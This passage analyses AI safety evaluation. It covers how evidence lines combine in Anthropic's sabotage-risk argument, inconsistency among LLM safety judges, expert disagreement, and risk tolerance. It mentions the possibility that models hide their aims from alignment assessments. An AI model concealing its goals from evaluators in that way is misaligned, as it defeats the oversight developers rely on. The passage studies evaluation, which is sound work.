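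How to combine doubts about separate claims depends on how the claims fit together. If a case depends on five claims all being true, and each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, whether or not the claims are related. A developer can therefore add up the doubts. But if three lines of evidence each support the same claim, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1% only if they are independent. If they could all mislead for the same reason, it could be as high as 10%.

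Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an early argument about misalignment risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out its argument more explicitly, in eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad results, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment.

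These four lines of evidence are better than one, but they aren't fully independent. If models can hide their aims from Anthropic's assessments, the company may have misjudged its earlier models as well as the current ones, and the first and fourth lines would fail together. The analysis of training is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend as much on observing a model misbehave.

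### Disagreements that a shared budget can't settle

Some verdicts still differ when evaluators see the same answers. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity with OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, that answering two clearly wouldn't, and that the other seven were borderline. In one borderline case, Llama 3 had written a bland telephone script for a political campaign. Whether that counts as prohibited campaign material depends on how someone reads the policy, so generating more scripts wouldn't settle it.

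Automatic judges differ in their standards too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku rated most answers in one category unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Other judges were more lenient, although all the judges agreed more closely on violence. Calling Haiku's ratings false positives would assume that a model may give such advice, which is the point the judges disagree on.

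Experts don't always provide a neutral standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated answers about mental health, and their level of disagreement depended on which model had written the answer. They disagreed most about the handling of boundaries when rating GPT-5, and about the severity and likelihood of harm when rating Claude 4 Sonnet. An average score would hide these differences. Evaluators can instead publish a verdict under each standard and let readers choose, as long as they fix the standards before seeing which model benefits.

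People who agree on every measurement can also disagree about how much catastrophic risk to accept. METR and Anthropic both judged the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low but not zero. One reader may find that acceptable because the expected harm is small, while another may reject any avoidable chance of catastrophe. More testing can narrow the estimate, but it can't settle whether the model's benefits justify the risk.

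Two verdicts may concern properties that a model can have separately, such as holding dangerous knowledge and being willing to share it. If a probe finds the knowledge but no red team can extract it, a company that keeps the weights private may reasonably rely more on the red-team result. If the company later publishes the weights, the probe's finding becomes more important.
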